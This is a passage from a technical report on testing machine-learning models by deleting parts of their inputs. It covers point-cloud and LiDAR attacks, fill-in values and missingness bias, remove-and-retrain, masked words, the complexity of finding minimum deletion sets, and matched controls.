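They also tried several strategies based on PointNet's critical set, the points that supply its channel maxima. The most effective one, repeatedly deleting the points that supplied the most maxima, lowered PointNet's accuracy to 58.1%. Deleting points by gradient score lowered it 13.8 percentage points further. Counting maxima treats all channels alike, while the gradient reflects how much each channel matters for the correct class. The gap was wider on 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned into point clouds, where PointNet's accuracy was 80.0% after the critical-set strategy and 49.2% after deletion by gradient score.

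DGCNN lost the least accuracy on both datasets. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it combines local and global information and can make up for missing parts, whereas PointNet doesn't capture local structure. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the score were worse at identifying DGCNN's important points.

The last column shows that deleting points with negative scores improves accuracy. These points are scattered over the object, and Zheng and colleagues compare the effect to removing noise. The tester can't get this improvement without already knowing what the object is, because the scores depend on the loss, which depends on the correct answer. Still, the improvement shows that some points in an ordinary scan push a network towards the wrong class.

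### Redundant elements

Leave-one-out measures real deletions and a gradient only estimates them, so leave-one-out might seem the safer choice when a tester can afford it. It has a serious weakness, which a model with three elements is enough to show. The model computes max(a, b) + c, with a = b = 3 and c = 1, and answers "yes" if the score is 2 or more. A deleted element counts as zero. (On real inputs, the choice of fill-in value is a problem of its own.)

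| Deleted | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | yes |
| a | 4 | yes |
| b | 4 | yes |
| c | 3 | yes |
| a and c | 3 | yes |
| b and c | 3 | yes |
| a and b | 1 | no |
| All three | 0 | no |

Leave-one-out gives a and b no influence, because deleting either one doesn't change the score while the other remains, so only c appears to matter. A greedy search, which always deletes the element with the most influence, therefore starts with c, leaving a score of 3. The influence of a and of b is still zero, so the search deletes one of them arbitrarily and then the other, and the answer changes only when nothing is left. Putting c back gives a score of 1 and the answer stays "no", while putting back a or b would restore "yes". The final deletion set is therefore {a, b}, the two elements that leave-one-out scored as irrelevant, and it is also the minimum deletion set.

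Recalculating the leave-one-out scores didn't help in this example, but recalculating gradients does. Suppose a is 3.01, to avoid a tie. The score then has a slope of 1 with respect to a and c, and 0 with respect to b, since a small change in b doesn't affect the maximum. Multiplying each slope by the element's value estimates the effect of deleting it: 3.01 for a, 1 for c and 0 for b. A tester who calculates these estimates only once will delete a, then c, then b, and again need all three deletions. A tester who recalculates after deleting a will find that b's estimate is now 3 and delete b next, which gives {a, b}.

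Redundancy is one kind of interaction, where the effect of deleting several elements together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Here a and b each have a separate effect of 0, but their joint effect is 3. The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum. If the model computed min(a, b) + c, deleting either a or b would lower the score by 3, but then deleting the other would not lower it further. A ranking calculated once would place both near the top, so following it would waste a deletion. Neighbouring points in a scan are largely redundant. Zheng and colleagues found that more rounds of recalculation did more damage, and that the deleted points formed clusters, such as the whole base of a lamp. One would expect clusters if the search has to remove a point's substitutes along with the point.

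Redundancy may also explain why two attacks on PointNet gave very different results. Zheng and colleagues' attack reduced the network's accuracy to 44.3%, while the 2019 attack by Zhang and colleagues left it at 67.58%, though both deleted the same number of points from scans of the same density. Zhang and colleagues' score estimates the leave-one-out effect from the gap between each channel's largest and second-largest values. If two neighbouring points have almost the same value, the gap is close to zero and both get low scores, however much the channel matters. Zheng and colleagues' score doesn't use this gap. Zhang and colleagues rescored the points after every deletion, five times as often as Zheng and colleagues, so too little recalculation can't be the reason their attack was weaker. Each team trained its own PointNet, so differences between the networks may explain part of the difference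 in accuracy.

### Irreducible sets that are not the smallest

Restoring unnecessary deletions, as Iterative Salience Occlusion does, corrected the greedy search's result in the three-element example. Restoring can fall short after a poor ranking, as it did with the brightness model, and even after a ranking by exact leave-one-out scores. Suppose a model computes max(a, b) + c + d + e, with a = b = 3 and the other three elements worth 1 each, and answers "yes" at 4 or more. The intact score is 6. Leave-one-out gives c, d and e an influence of 1 each and gives a and b an influence of 0, so a greedy search deletes c, d and e, which lowers the score to 3 and changes the answer. Restoring any one of them brings the score back to 4 and the answer back to "yes", so the set {c, d, e} is irreducible. But deleting only a and b also lowers the score to 3. The restoring step cannot find {a, b}, because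 the search never deleted either element.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) formalize this distinction in *Unifying Formal Explanations*. They call a set cardinally minimal if no smaller set works, and subset-minimal if no smaller set inside it works. Every cardinally minimal set is subset-minimal, but not the other way round. They also prove that a greedy search that tests one element at a time can fail to reach even a subset-minimal set when explaining a single prediction.

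A set of deleted elements can pass the one-at-a-time check and still be larger than necessary. Suppose a model computes |u − v| + w, with all three elements equal to 1, and answers "yes" if the score is at least 1. Deleting all three by setting them to 0 changes the answer to "no", and restoring any one of them changes it back, so the set passes the check. But restoring u and v together leaves the score at 0 because they cancel out, so deleting w alone would have been enough.

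Checking one element at a time can be unreliable because a deletion test replaces each deleted element with a value fixed in advance, so deleting another element can undo a change in the model's answer. If testers could give the chosen elements any values, they could leave the additional element at its original value. Adding it to the set could then never undo the change, and checking one element at a time would be reliable.

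### Why no fast method can promise the smallest set

For some models, the smallest set is easy to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied models with yes-or-no inputs in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, looking for the fewest inputs one must flip to change the answer. They proved that for a perceptron, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, one can find this set by sorting the inputs by their contribution and flipping them from the top until the answer changes. The brightness model from the start of the report works the same way, so deleting its brightest pixels first gave a minimum deletion set.

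For multilayer networks, however, Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. No known method solves such problems in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

Barceló and colleagues' proof uses the vertex-cover problem, which was already known to be NP-complete. The problem is to choose as few junctions on a road map as possible so that every road has a chosen junction at one end or both. They turned the map into a network with one input per junction, all initially off, whose answer changes once the inputs that are on touch every road. The same idea works for deletion if all the inputs start on and the network answers "yes" as long as some road still has both its junctions. The answer then becomes "no" exactly when the deleted junctions touch every road. A fast way to find minimum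 deletion sets in every network would therefore also solve every vertex-cover problem quickly.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) also considers sufficient reasons, which are sets of elements that fix the answer whatever values the other elements take. According to the paper, a set of elements can flip the answer exactly when the elements outside the set are not sufficient.

| Task | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
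|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fewest changes that alter the answer | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Check whether a given set is sufficient | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Fast" means that the running time is at most a fixed power of the input size. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. In a neural network, deletion sets are easier to work with than sufficient sets, because one run of the model is enough to check a proposed deletion. Checking a sufficient set requires showing that no combination of values for the remaining elements would change the model's decision.

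These results concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and the problem may be much easier for a trained network on an ordinary input. A tester can also find very small deletion sets by brute force. If deleting some pair of points from a 1,024-point scan changes the answer, testing every pair will find it in about half a million runs.

Even approximating the smallest set is hard. Bassan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest size for a single input to a neural network. Their proof covers the case in which all replacement values come from one reference example, as in a deletion test with a fixed fill-in value. They found that the problem is much easier when one set of input positions is chosen for a whole dataset, so that altering those positions changes predictions on average. If the inputs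 are statistically independent, a greedy search then finds a set whose size is within a factor of the smallest that grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. This is of little use for point clouds, because the tenth point in one scan doesn't correspond to the tenth point in another.

Another approach is to restrict the model. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* deals with additive models, which sum the outputs of small networks that each take only a few inputs. If the inputs fall into separate groups, the largest possible shift in the model's score is the sum of the largest shifts each group can cause, and the answer can flip only if that sum exceeds the original score. An optimisation program can then find the smallest set of inputs able to flip the answer. Classifiers such as PointNet lack this structure because they mix all their inputs.

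### Deleting points from street scenes

The experiments so far used single objects, cut out and centred, but a self-driving car's software has to find the objects first. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) extended targeted deletion to detectors, which take a laser (LiDAR) scan of a whole street and draw a 3D box around each car, pedestrian and cyclist.

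Sliding points to the centre makes little sense in a street with many objects, so the method scores each point by the size of the gradient of the detection loss with respect to its coordinates. A point scores high if moving it would strongly change the loss in either direction, so the method may delete some points that were misleading the detector. Most detectors that divide space into small cubes start by averaging the points in each cube, which gives those points identical gradients and therefore identical scores.

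Zhang, Hou and Yuan removed 2% of each scan in ten rounds, recalculating the scores each time. They then divided each detector's mean average precision (a standard measure of detection accuracy) on the altered scans by its precision on the intact ones. This ratio averaged 62.50% across eight detectors on the KITTI driving dataset. Moving points by up to 10 cm gave a lower average ratio, 47.29%, but the results varied far more between detectors, from 7.28% to 80.24%.

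Deleting 2% of the points in a scene may be enough to erase small or distant objects completely, because most of a street scan is road, walls and vegetation, and a distant pedestrian may account for only a handful of points. In Waymo, the other driving dataset they used, some labelled objects have five points or fewer. A detector can hardly be faulted for missing an object that is no longer in the scan.

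The most revealing experiment tested how well deletions transfer between detectors. It used one detector's gradients to choose which points to delete, then fed the reduced scans to another detector. The table compares the damage from deletions chosen with each detector's own gradients to the damage from deletions chosen with the gradients of PDV, a detector that accounts for point density. A lower ratio means more damage.

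| Detector tested | Points chosen with its own gradients (%) | Points chosen with PDV's gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 67.92 | 47.90 |
| Voxel-RCNN | 64.84 | 49.47 |
| PDV | 48.13 | 48.13 |
| PointPillar | 65.14 | 49.42 |
| Part-A² | 64.54 | 49.11 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.21 | 50.78 |
| 3DSSD | 57.75 | 53.14 |
| PointRCNN | 68.49 | 43.85 |

PDV's gradients were a better guide to the weak points of all seven other detectors than those detectors' own gradients, which ought to be the best guide with white-box access. Using PDV's gradients for every detector lowers the average ratio from 62.50% to about 49%.

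The ranking of the detectors also changes. When each detector's own gradients are used to choose which points to delete, PointRCNN is the most robust of the eight and PDV by far the most fragile. When PDV's gradients are used to choose the points for all eight, PointRCNN comes last and PDV third from last, though the results are fairly close. Zhang, Hou and Yuan attribute PDV's weakness to its use of point density, which could make it sensitive to missing points. The second column supports a different explanation, that PDV's gradients are unusually good at locating points that every detector depends on. A safety team that compared the detectors by the first column alone would have chosen PointRCNN, which did worst in the second.

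A failed search therefore doesn't mean that every search would fail, so these ratios, like the accuracies measured with Iterative Salience Occlusion, are upper bounds on worst-case robustness. Testers can tighten these bounds by running several searches on every input and counting the model as failing on that input if any search succeeds. Two searches that each leave a classifier with 60% accuracy may cause errors on different inputs, so the combined accuracy could be as low as 20%.

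## What takes the place of a deleted part

Many models cannot run on an input with a gap in it, so the tester has to replace the deleted part with a fill-in value. The choice of value can determine whether a decision looks fragile or robust. In the brightness model from the start of the report, deleted pixels turned black, and two deletions brought the total from 2.8 to below the threshold of 1.4. If deleted pixels turn mid-grey instead, which counts as 0.5, no deletion can change the answer. The lowest possible total is then 2.1, which comes from replacing the three brightest pixels (0.9, 0.7 and 0.6).

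### Which models can take a gap

PointNet pools over however many points it receives, so a tester can leave some out without replacing them. Voxel grids are nearly as easy to handle, because deleting points turns occupied cells into empty ones, and every grid in the training data has plenty of empty cells.

Transformers can also run on fewer elements. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this with a vision transformer. The model cuts a photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can drop the tokens of the deleted patches before those layers. The remaining tokens keep their original positions. In text, a tester can also remove a word entirely, but this moves every later word one place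 forward. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) points out that language models often represent a word differently depending on its position, so removing one word can also change how the model represents the words after it.

A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, so it needs a number at every position. If a filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, its output on a row of four pixels with value 0.6 is 0, 0, 0. If the tester blacks out the third pixel, the output becomes 0, −0.6, 0.6, which indicates two strong edges that were not in the picture. Filling it with grey, at 0.5, gives 0, −0.1, 0.1. The false edges are weaker with grey here, but a grey patch would also create edges on a black cat, where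 a black patch would not.

### What each fill-in adds or leaks

| Fill-in | What it adds | What it can leak or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Sharp edges, and patterns such as a crossword grid | Dark objects barely change |
| Average grey of the dataset | Weaker edges | Grey objects barely change |
| Random colours or noise | Textures that photographs rarely contain | The outline of the deleted region |
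| Blur | Little | The rough shape and colour of what was there |
| Inpainting, where a second model paints in plausible content | Whatever the second model invents | May put the deleted object back |
| Mask token or unknown-word token | A symbol that may be rare or absent in training text | Where words are missing, and how many |
| True removal | Nothing in the gap | Positions of the remaining parts may shift, or may show where the gap is |

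Black is a popular replacement because zeros seem neutral, but Jain and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when a model adds constants to its sums or when only part of the picture is black. They also tried the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image and a random colour for every pixel, and the results closely matched those for black. Blurring distorted the predictions less, but it hardly counts as deletion, because they could still roughly tell what most images showed even when they blurred the whole image.

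*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends blurring and inpainting as good candidates, but notes that the field has not agreed on a best method. Balasubramanian and Feizi object to both in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*. A model may be insensitive to a slight blur in a region and still rely heavily on that region. If a tester deletes a dog's snout, an inpainting model may well paint a snout back in, since that is the most likely thing to find there.

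### Wrong answers that come from the hole

A model learns to handle inputs like those in its training data. An image with black squares is unlike any of them, so a wrong answer may come from the squares themselves and have little to do with what they cover. This is the main objection to deletion tests. Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias.

They compared ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for ViT-S. When they removed a random half of each picture, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the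 picture was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

These models differ in both architecture and method of deletion, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out patches. It still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with dropped tokens, so both differences matter. They ranked the patches for both models by a ResNet-50's scores, which makes the "most relevant first" test easier for ViT-S but can't explain the results for random deletion. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial perturbations showed the same bias as the ordinary one.

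The bias can also hide the difference between targeted and random deletion. Jain and colleagues ranked patches with LIME, which infers influence scores from many trial deletions, and then blacked out the top-ranked patches. ResNet-50's answers changed about equally fast whether the ranking came from the same network, another copy of it, the transformer ViT-S or a random draw. When they tested ViT-S by dropping tokens instead, its own ranking changed its answers fastest, as expected. A tester who had only the ResNet-50 results might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't depend on any particular patches, because the effect of the black squares hid the effect of losing what the patches showed.

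Sridhar and colleagues describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but classified the scan as healthy after they blacked out irrelevant regions, even though the tumour was still visible. To measure this kind of shift across a dataset, they compare how often a model chooses each class before and after deletion. If pₖ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class k, and qₖ is the share after deletion, the bias is Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), which is 0 when the shares don't change. For example, if a model divides intact scans evenly between "tumour" and "healthy" but classifies 90% of the masked scans as healthy, the bias is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

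The score counts every shift as bias, even though answering "healthy" more often is reasonable if the deletions cover most tumours. The score can also miss errors that cancel out. A model that changed every "tumour" answer to "healthy" and every "healthy" answer to "tumour" would get all its answers wrong relative to the originals and still score 0 in this example.

### Running a convolutional network around the gap

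Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking to bring convolutional networks closer to truly removing pixels. The method carries a map of the deleted pixels through the network alongside the image.

1. Before each filter runs, fill a narrow strip just inside the hole with averages of the neighbouring pixels, so that the hole has no sharp edge.
2. Run the filter as usual.
3. Update the map. A position counts as present if at least one of the values that fed into it was present.
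4. Repeat this at every layer. When the network finally averages over the whole picture, average only over the positions that are present.

ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet with half of the patches deleted at random, without retraining. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of patches deleted, so a higher number means less damage. The order of deletion comes from published maps of the regions that matter for each class.

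| Fill-in | Random order | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

When deleted patches are filled with black or grey, deleting patches at random does more damage than deleting the most relevant ones first. This is the reverse of what should happen if the relevant patches matter most. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares resemble a maze or a crossword, whereas the most relevant patches usually lie together and form a single blob. Layer masking restores the expected order. The reversal also disappears, even with black, when the deleted pieces are irregular segments that follow the picture's contours.

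A hole carries information in its shape as well as its colour. If a tester cuts out a pair of sunglasses exactly along their outline, this leaves a black hole shaped like sunglasses, and ResNet-50 may still classify the image as sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this by cutting the mask into quarters and moving each to the opposite corner, which keeps the hole's area and colour but destroys its outline. Of the methods compared, layer masking gave the lowest average accuracy when the mask had the object's outline and the highest when the mask was broken up, so it revealed the least about the shape. With black and grey fill-ins, the network could still recognise removed objects such as sunglasses and obelisks. Fill-ins can also lead the network to a wrong answer, and after black masking it often classified the prairie grouse as a black grouse.

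Layer masking needs white-box access because it changes the calculation at every layer. It also tests something slightly different from the deployed network. A camera supplies a value for every pixel, so the deployed network has to process the colour of any real obstruction.

### Remove and retrain

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* as a way to grade influence scores.

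1. Train a network on intact images and use it to score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, with the average colour of the dataset.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images. Do this five times to average out chance differences.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the scores.

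A ResNet-50 trained on intact ImageNet images reached 76.68% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels in the test images were replaced. Networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore hold enough information for at least 63.53% accuracy, so lost information explains at most about 13 of the 76 percentage points that the original network lost. The rest of the drop comes from that network's inability to use the remaining pixels.

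The table shows accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels deleted. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both add random noise to the picture 15 times and compute the gradient each time. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

| How Hooker and colleagues chose the pixels | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 |
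| Edges in the picture | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 66.75 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 |

After retraining, deleting the pixels that plain gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than deleting random pixels, and the same happened on datasets of birds and food. Without retraining, gradients had appeared to work. Hooker and colleagues concluded that gradients are no better than a random guess at finding the informative pixels. They also noticed that the two successful methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others scatter their deletions and leave neighbouring pixels that the network can use instead. Gradients may also have done poorly because the new network can learn from the shape of the deleted area. A gradient-based mask depends on the picture, so its shape may reveal the class, as the sunglasses did, which a random mask cannot do. This would make gradients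 look worse than they are.

ROAR measures whether the deleted pixels held information that a new network can't find elsewhere. It doesn't measure the robustness of the original network, which isn't used after the first step. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their ears alone. Deleting the ears makes it fail, and a deletion test should detect this. But a new network trained on images of dogs with the ears deleted would learn to use the muzzle and lose hardly any accuracy, so the ears would count as unimportant under ROAR.

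An experiment that Hooker and colleagues present in favour of retraining shows the same difference. They generated examples of 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the answer, and deleted the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly in the fixed model but, with retraining, stayed level until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues took this to be the correct result for a ranking that puts useless numbers first. But their formula adds the same random disturbance, in differing strengths, to all 16 numbers, so a linear model can use the 12 to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the four. If it does, deleting the 12 does real harm, because the model can no longer cancel the disturbance. A robustness test should count that failure, even though retraining removes it.

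The method is also expensive. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, a total of 2,700 training runs.

### Masked words

Deleting words raises problems similar to those of deleting pixels, although it seems easier. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) studied tests that mask the most influential words one after another until a text classifier changes its answer. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two transformer language models that predate today's chatbots. One example was a phrase from a favourable film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". The table shows a classifier's confidence that the review was positive, first when an unknown-word token replaced each word and then when the words were deleted outright.

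| Words gone | Replaced by the token (%) | Deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| beautiful, images | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The, and | 94.8 | 94.6 |

After three deletions, the choice of fill-in makes a difference of 16 percentage points. The classifier's confidence then rises again as the phrase loses its remaining meaning, and it rates the single word "words" as a strongly positive review. The classifier has to produce an output for any input, and its output for a nearly empty text has little to do with films.

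Crothers and colleagues checked how unusual masked texts are by comparing the models' internal representations of them with those of ordinary texts. In film-review sentences, which averaged about 12 tokens, masking just two moved the representations far outside the usual range. Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens, so a few masks mattered less, but changing the answer usually took many more masks. Crothers and colleagues infer that the unfamiliar inputs may cause the changed answers, but the experiment shows only that unfamiliar inputs and changed answers are correlated.

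Similar models can react very differently to masking. BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate at classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic or not. However many words the researchers masked, BERT's answer never changed for 9% of the comments, and RoBERTa's never changed for 86%. On average, BERT's answer changed once 69.6% of the tokens were masked and RoBERTa's once 88.2% were, counting an answer that never changed as 100%. RoBERTa's average combines two very different groups of comments. Since 86% of the comments count as 100%, its answers on the other 14% must have changed after an average of only about 16% of the tokens were masked.

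About 91% of those comments were harmless to begin with, and masking words in a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues therefore argue that iterative masking can amount to an adversarial attack on individual tokens, since it looks for the fewest changes that produce a wrong answer. In one of their examples, replacing "vote" with the unknown-word token moved a news item about a recall vote in Venezuela from "world news" to "business news". An ordinary word-substitution attack picked the same word, replaced it with "election" and got the same wrong answer. The classifier depended too heavily on "vote". The strange token can't be the whole explanation, because "election" is a normal word in that sentence.

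### Newer models and corrections to the output

Sridhar and colleagues tested whether missingness bias can be reduced by correcting a model's outputs while leaving the model unchanged. Their correction replaces the list of class scores z with Wz + b. They chose the matrix W and the constants b to make the corrected output for a masked input match the model's original output for the intact one. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. They tested the correction on medical data with a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It reduced the bias and often did better than retraining or changing the architecture. Changing the fill-in gave inconsistent results. XGBoost can accept missing values directly, but using this feature made the bias worse on two datasets, so even true removal is not always neutral.

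If such a simple correction restores the right answers, the information must still have reached the model's outputs, and the deletion mainly biased the model towards one class. The correction is therefore useful for diagnosis, but a tester shouldn't report the corrected model's robustness as the original's. The correction also rewards the model for repeating its original answer when the deletion has removed all the evidence for it.

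For models that take both pictures and text, a tester can withhold one of the two entirely. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gave ten vision-language models either both inputs or one alone. On the task with the largest effect, restoring the missing input changed a median of 70.1% of answers across the models. These changes could come from the lost information or from the unfamiliar kind of query, so the same controls apply as when part of an image is deleted.

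### Perturbing the chosen parts instead

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, avoid fill-ins altogether. They argue that any fixed value favours the elements furthest from it. With black, for instance, bright pixels look important and a dark-coloured dog may not register at all. They propose to leave every element in place and measure how small a change to a chosen set S is enough to alter the decision:

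ε(S) = the smallest ‖δ‖ₚ such that D(x + δ) ≠ D(x), with δ = 0 outside S.

Here δ is the change to the input, D is the model's choice, and distance is measured with p = 2. A small ε(S) means that the decision is sensitive to the elements in S. ε is also calculated for all the elements outside S, and this value should be large if S contains everything that matters to the decision.

In the brightness model, the total has to fall by 1.4 before the answer becomes "dark". For any pair of pixels, the smallest change that does this lowers each by 0.7, which gives an l₂ distance of 0.99. The two brightest pixels and the two darkest therefore get the same score, provided that pixel values may go below 0, which the formula allows. This removes the preference for bright pixels, since all five have equal weight in the total. It also removes the difference a deletion test is meant to measure, namely that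 blacking out the two brightest pixels changes the answer while blacking out the two darkest doesn't.

Hsieh and colleagues make a good case that fill-ins distort comparisons. They tested several methods of computing influence scores by deleting the top-ranked elements, and varied the fill-in between 0 and 1. Methods that use 0 internally did much better when the test also used a value near 0, and much worse when it used 0.75 or 1. On ImageNet, by their own measure, leave-one-out scores with a fill-in of 0 did slightly worse than a random ranking (58.46 compared with 56.11, where lower is better), while plain gradients scored 45.53. Each figure averages only 100 images.

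But their alternative has drawbacks. Computing ε exactly is intractable for modern networks, so they use projected gradient descent, which finds an upper limit and needs white-box access. The change δ can also add features, which no deletion could do. In a handwritten 7, their method marks black areas where a white stroke would turn the digit into a 9. Most importantly, ε(S) measures sensitivity to the smallest harmful change, while losing an element altogether is usually a large change. A network can therefore react strongly to tiny changes in a region and still predict correctly when that region is deleted.

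### Telling the two causes apart

To find out why a deletion changed an answer, a tester can start by repeating the deletion with several fill-ins. If the answer changes with black, grey and blur alike, the lost content is a more likely cause than any one colour. Using one fill-in to compute the influence scores and another for the test helps keep the two from sharing a bias. Jain and colleagues computed LIME scores for ResNet-50 with eight different colours and found that the top-ranked patches agreed barely more often than random ones would. But all these colours leave a hole of the same shape, so comparing them can't rule out an effect of the outline. Dropping tokens or using layer masking can rule out that effect, as far as the model allows.

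Random deletion with the same fill-in shows how much damage the holes do by themselves, but only if those holes resemble the targeted ones. The crossword effect made random deletion more damaging than targeted deletion in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment, so subtracting one from the other would have given the relevant patches a negative influence. A better control moves the targeted mask, with its shape intact, to another part of the picture. (Whether that part contains evidence for the answer is a separate matter.)

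A tester can also check the result with a copy of the model trained on masked inputs. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out in every picture. Deletion then affected its answers much less, and deleting patches in the order of its own LIME ranking hurt its performance more than deleting them in random order. If such a copy still answers correctly after a deletion that makes the original fail, the remaining input probably held enough information, and the original failed to use it. If both fail, the deletion more likely removed something necessary. Retraining made little difference for ViT-S with dropped tokens, so a tester can skip this step there.

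The retrained copy can still use the holes as clues. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches, and it performed well even when large parts of a picture were greyed out. For classes such as sunglasses, it still used the shape of the hole. A correct answer from the copy is therefore more convincing if it stays the same after the mask is cut up and the pieces are rearranged.

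## When a changed answer is a failure

A model's answer can reasonably change once the evidence for it has been deleted. Zheng and colleagues cut PointNet's accuracy by about half, to 44.3%, by deleting points from scans, but people also mistook several of the reduced scans for other objects. A bench, for example, can fool people after losing the 5% of its points with the highest scores. They present this as a success because it shows that their scores identify the parts people rely on too. In a robustness test it weakens the result, because the network's new answer is hardly a mistake if a person can't recognise the bench either. Zheng and colleagues didn't count how many scans people misidentified, so an unknown share of PointNet's errors were reasonable changes of answer rather than real failures.

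### Four outcomes of a deletion

Evidence here means the elements a person would need to justify the correct answer. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a red umbrella on a beach and asked what colour the umbrella is. Deleting the umbrella removes the evidence, but deleting the sand does not. If the model answered correctly at first, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The model keeps its answer | The model changes its answer |
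|---|---|---|
| The rest of the input still determines the answer | Correct | Brittleness |
| The rest of the input no longer determines the answer | Insensitivity, if the model stays confident | Reasonable |

In the bottom row, whether an answer counts as a failure depends on the model's confidence, because a classifier must output one of its labels. Once the umbrella is gone, keeping "red" at a confidence close to chance is harmless. Keeping "red" or switching to "blue" at 95% is a failure, because nothing left in the picture supports that much confidence in either colour.

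The condition that defined a successful deletion at the start of the report, D(x′) ≠ D(x), covers every case in the right-hand column and no others, so it counts reasonable changes as failures and misses insensitivity. Suppose a tester makes one deletion in each of 100 scans of cars, and 60 of the reduced scans still show a recognisable car. Model A changes its answer on 6 of those 60. On the other 40, it changes its answer with low confidence 36 times and confidently keeps "car" 4 times. Model B confidently answers "car" to anything. Under the original condition, A fails 42 times and B never fails. If we count brittleness and insensitivity instead, A fails 10 times and B fails 40 times.

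Targeted deletion makes it harder to tell whether a changed answer is a failure. If a model relies on exactly the right parts of an input, those parts have the highest influence scores, so targeted deletion removes the evidence first and accuracy drops at once. If a model guesses an umbrella's colour from the beach around it, targeted deletion removes the beach first, and accuracy may drop just as quickly. The two deletion curves can look the same, although only the second model is brittle. To tell them apart, the tester has to know which deleted elements were evidence.

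### Matched controls

A matched control is a second deletion from the same input, equal in size to the first, that removes something other than evidence. Both deletions use the same fill-in value, so if one does much more damage, the likely cause is the content it removed.

Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, applied this to Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that answers questions about pictures. The questions came from GQA, a dataset of photographs with labelled boxes around their objects. For each question, Muhamath took the box around the object the question depended on and covered 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its area with a grey rectangle. This made 176 trajectories of five steps each, or 880 masking conditions. For the control, Muhamath searched elsewhere in the picture for a box of the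 same width and height that overlapped other labelled objects as little as possible, and found one in 170 cases.

On those 170 pictures, the model answered 64.1% of the questions correctly with nothing masked, 35.9% with the evidence fully masked and 63.5% with the control area masked. Masking the evidence lowered accuracy by 28.2 percentage points, and masking the control area lowered it by 0.6, a net loss of one question. The difference between the two drops has a 95% confidence interval of 20.0 to 34.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

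The 28.2-point drop in accuracy is not a robustness failure, because a model that can't see the object should lose accuracy. This one may have lost too little, since it was still right about 61 of the 170 pictures. Muhamath attributes some of these correct answers to context and to the model's prior expectations. A model can, for example, answer "yellow" about a masked banana without seeing the banana. If it answers confidently, a tester who looks only at accuracy will count the guess as a success.

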